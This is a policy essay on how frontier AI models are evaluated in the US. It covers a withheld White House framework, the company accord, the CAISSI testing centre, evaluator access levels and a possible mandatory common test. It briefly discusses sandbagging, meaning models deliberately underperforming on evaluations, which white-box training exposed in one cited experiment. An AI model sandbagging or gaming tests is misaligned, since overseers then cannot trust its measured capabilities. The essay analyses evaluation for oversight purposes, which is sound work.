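If the government gives every model the same tasks under the same conditions, officials will have comparable scores for several firms, but the public won't. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the agencies finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected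 to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

Classifying a benchmark, like keeping any test private, prevents developers from training on the questions but makes mistakes harder to find. OpenAI noticed apparently unsolvable tasks in ExploitGym, but few people would be able to notice such tasks in a classified benchmark.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the threshold and decide which models reach it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors. These centres have secure facilities and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. But they depend on contracts from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the developers than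 of the NSA, whose work they would be checking.

The framework is voluntary, but the government may still restrict the models of a developer that stays out. Forlini notes that in June the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market until the company had strengthened their security.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, to have both an internal team and an external auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works, and to have a board committee oversee the process (Mascellino, 2026).

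Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. An auditor could therefore approve two companies' controls even though the companies had tested for different things.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on December 3 the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. Those standards could include a shared harness or a minimum token budget, but nothing announced so far requires either.

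A common test might also come from the industry. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, the head of the government's AI task force, may let AI companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such a body could revise a test much faster than a legislature, but the companies would be writing the tests used to assess them.

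### The US testing centre

The US government already had a body, CAISI, that published comparisons of models under matched conditions. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) as the administration adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI.

In June 2026 officials told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the UK's AISI still came out after that, and in October Scale AI announced the results of a chemistry benchmark it had worked on with the centre. In November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had been asking why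 since August.

CAISI's leadership has changed repeatedly. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST, Arvind Raman, was to stand in (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The Associated Press found that the centre still had no permanent director in November.

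In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press later described staff as reporting informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could alter or mute the centre's findings. Others expect that being closer to the president will bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

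The centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press figures. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, put the British budget at almost six times the centre's. It added that the centre was still testing leading models, but that nobody in the government or at the companies was legally required to act on its findings. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's models days before the export controls, with little effect on the decision to impose them.

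The loss of the centre's public reports matters more to anyone comparing developers than the reorganisation does. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, named the models, benchmarks and token budgets. If CAISSI now does equally careful work in private, officials can still compare models, but outsiders can't use its results to check a developer's claims or look for bias in the centre's methods.

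### Standards for outside evaluators

With less public testing by the US government, independent estimates depend more on what developers let private evaluators do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, each combining access to the model with information about it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
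|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also see some internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens | Substantial | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: full access to internal activity, and the ability to fine-tune | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the result |

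The level affects what an evaluator can find out. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question with probability 0.3. An evaluator with black-box access who asks ten times gets an estimate with a standard error of

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 10) ≈ 0.14

With grey-box access, the evaluator can read the probability of 0.3 from a single query if the model answers without reasoning first. White-box access also allows the kind of training that exposed the underperforming models in the sandbagging experiment by AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic.

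Charnock and colleagues treat time as a separate aspect of access. Some evaluators get no access before release, while others get more than 20 business days. AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Bova and colleagues' mathematical model, doubling the sensitivity of the tests halves the average shortfall in the estimate. If sensitivity grew in proportion to time, the average shortfall for an evaluator with 20 days would be a quarter of that for one with five. The real benefit is probably smaller, because evaluators tend to find the easiest things first.

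Developers have reasons to limit access. Evaluators can use next-token probabilities to work out a model's size, and could misuse a version without safeguards. Supervising them also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with methods common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, nondisclosure agreements and secure reading rooms.

They also match AL1 to the phrase "best practice" in the EU's Code, AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative". This is their interpretation, and it may be too generous to developers. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the Code lists access to a model's internal activity and to the version with the fewest safeguards as examples of adequate access. Black-box access at AL1 would not include access to internal activity.

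The levels would still be useful as labels. If one evaluator found no dangerous ability at AL1 and another found none at AL3, readers would know that the second result is much stronger evidence.

#### AEF-1 and embedded evaluators

The AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluator is examining. METR's pilot with four companies was an early use of the standard, and SecureBio has adopted it. But as Charnock and colleagues observe, AEF-1 doesn't specify which kind of access each type of test needs. Two evaluations could therefore both meet the standard with quite different access.

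In September 2026 several developers endorsed the idea of embedding evaluators inside their companies. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, responded with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for five conditions:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control, and have no owners, significant other business or results-based payments that tie them to AI companies.
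- Each company takes in several evaluation organisations and lets them publish where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies may redact only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or customers' privacy.
- Companies don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators' funding survives them.
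- Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

The second condition would help comparisons most because it would produce more pairs of estimates for the same model, along with the reasons for any gap between them. The third would prevent much of the permanent redaction that METR accepted in its pilot. Neither would make evaluators at different companies use the same tests. Several of the letter's signatories work for organisations that companies might embed, so they could benefit from its proposals. This doesn't make the conditions less reasonable.

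Companies can ignore the letter, and Associated Press points out that they can restrict evaluators' access or stop using them altogether.

### Whether to require a common test

A mandatory common test would stop developers from choosing benchmarks that make their models look good. It would also cover firms that publish nothing, which better reporting by Anthropic or OpenAI cannot do. If the regulator ran the test itself, it could use the same harness, budget and scoring rule for every model.

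However, a test written into law can quickly become outdated. If a legislature had mandated AISI's old limit of 2.5 million tokens, evaluators would now have to use a limit that understates the capabilities of the newest models most. Test methods are also unsettled. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act, even when they book a flight. Older tests check whether the agent booked the right flight and can miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

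Making a test mandatory also increases the incentive to cheat. If a high score can delay a release, every developer has a reason to find out the questions and train its model to fail them.

Besides keeping the questions secret, a regulator could replace some of them regularly. Suppose a test has 400 tasks and the regulator replaces the 100 oldest every six months. No task stays in use for more than two years, and evaluators can compare older and newer models using the 200 tasks shared by tests a year apart. This comparison is less precise than one using the full test. For a model that solves half the tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points on all 400 tasks and 7 on the shared 200.

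Uniform test conditions can also put some models at a disadvantage, as SWE-Test's common harness did with Qwen3.7-Max. A regulator that relied only on results from uniform conditions could miss a real ability.

These objections are strong against a single compulsory test that replaces all others, but much weaker against requiring one shared run in addition to each developer's best effort and publishing the conditions of both. ARC Prize plans to do something similar for its puzzle games. A shared run would add some work, but a developer that has built a test for its own harness has already done most of it.

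### What the rules hold constant

None of the rules above controls every factor that affects a score. The table below lists each factor with the rule or proposed standard that comes closest to controlling it.

| Factor behind a score | Closest rule or standard | Does it hold the factor constant between firms? |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Executive Order 14409: classified cyber benchmark | Perhaps, for hacking and for firms that take part |
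| Model version | STREAM: report the exact version | No, it only asks for disclosure |
| Safeguards on or off | EU Code: outside evaluators get the version with the fewest safeguards | Partly, and only in outside tests |
| Prompts, tools and harness | EU Code: at least state-of-the-art elicitation | No, it sets a minimum |
| Token budget | EU Code: match likely attackers | No, each developer judges what that means |
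| Number of attempts and scoring rule | STREAM: report the number of runs and the scoring method | No |
| Treatment of cheating | None | No |
| Chance | EU Code: large enough samples and repeated runs | No, there is no common sample size |
| Test questions in training data | EU Code: keep them out; Executive Order 14409: keep them secret | Partly |
| Sandbagging | EU Code: elicitation that minimises deception by the model | No, there is no common check |
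| Capability threshold | Executive Order 14409: the NSA sets one for hacking | Only for hacking; otherwise developers set their own |
| Outside evaluators' access and time | Charnock and colleagues' levels; AEF-1; the September letter | No, all three are voluntary |
| Choice of outside evaluator | White House accord: each company hires its own | No |
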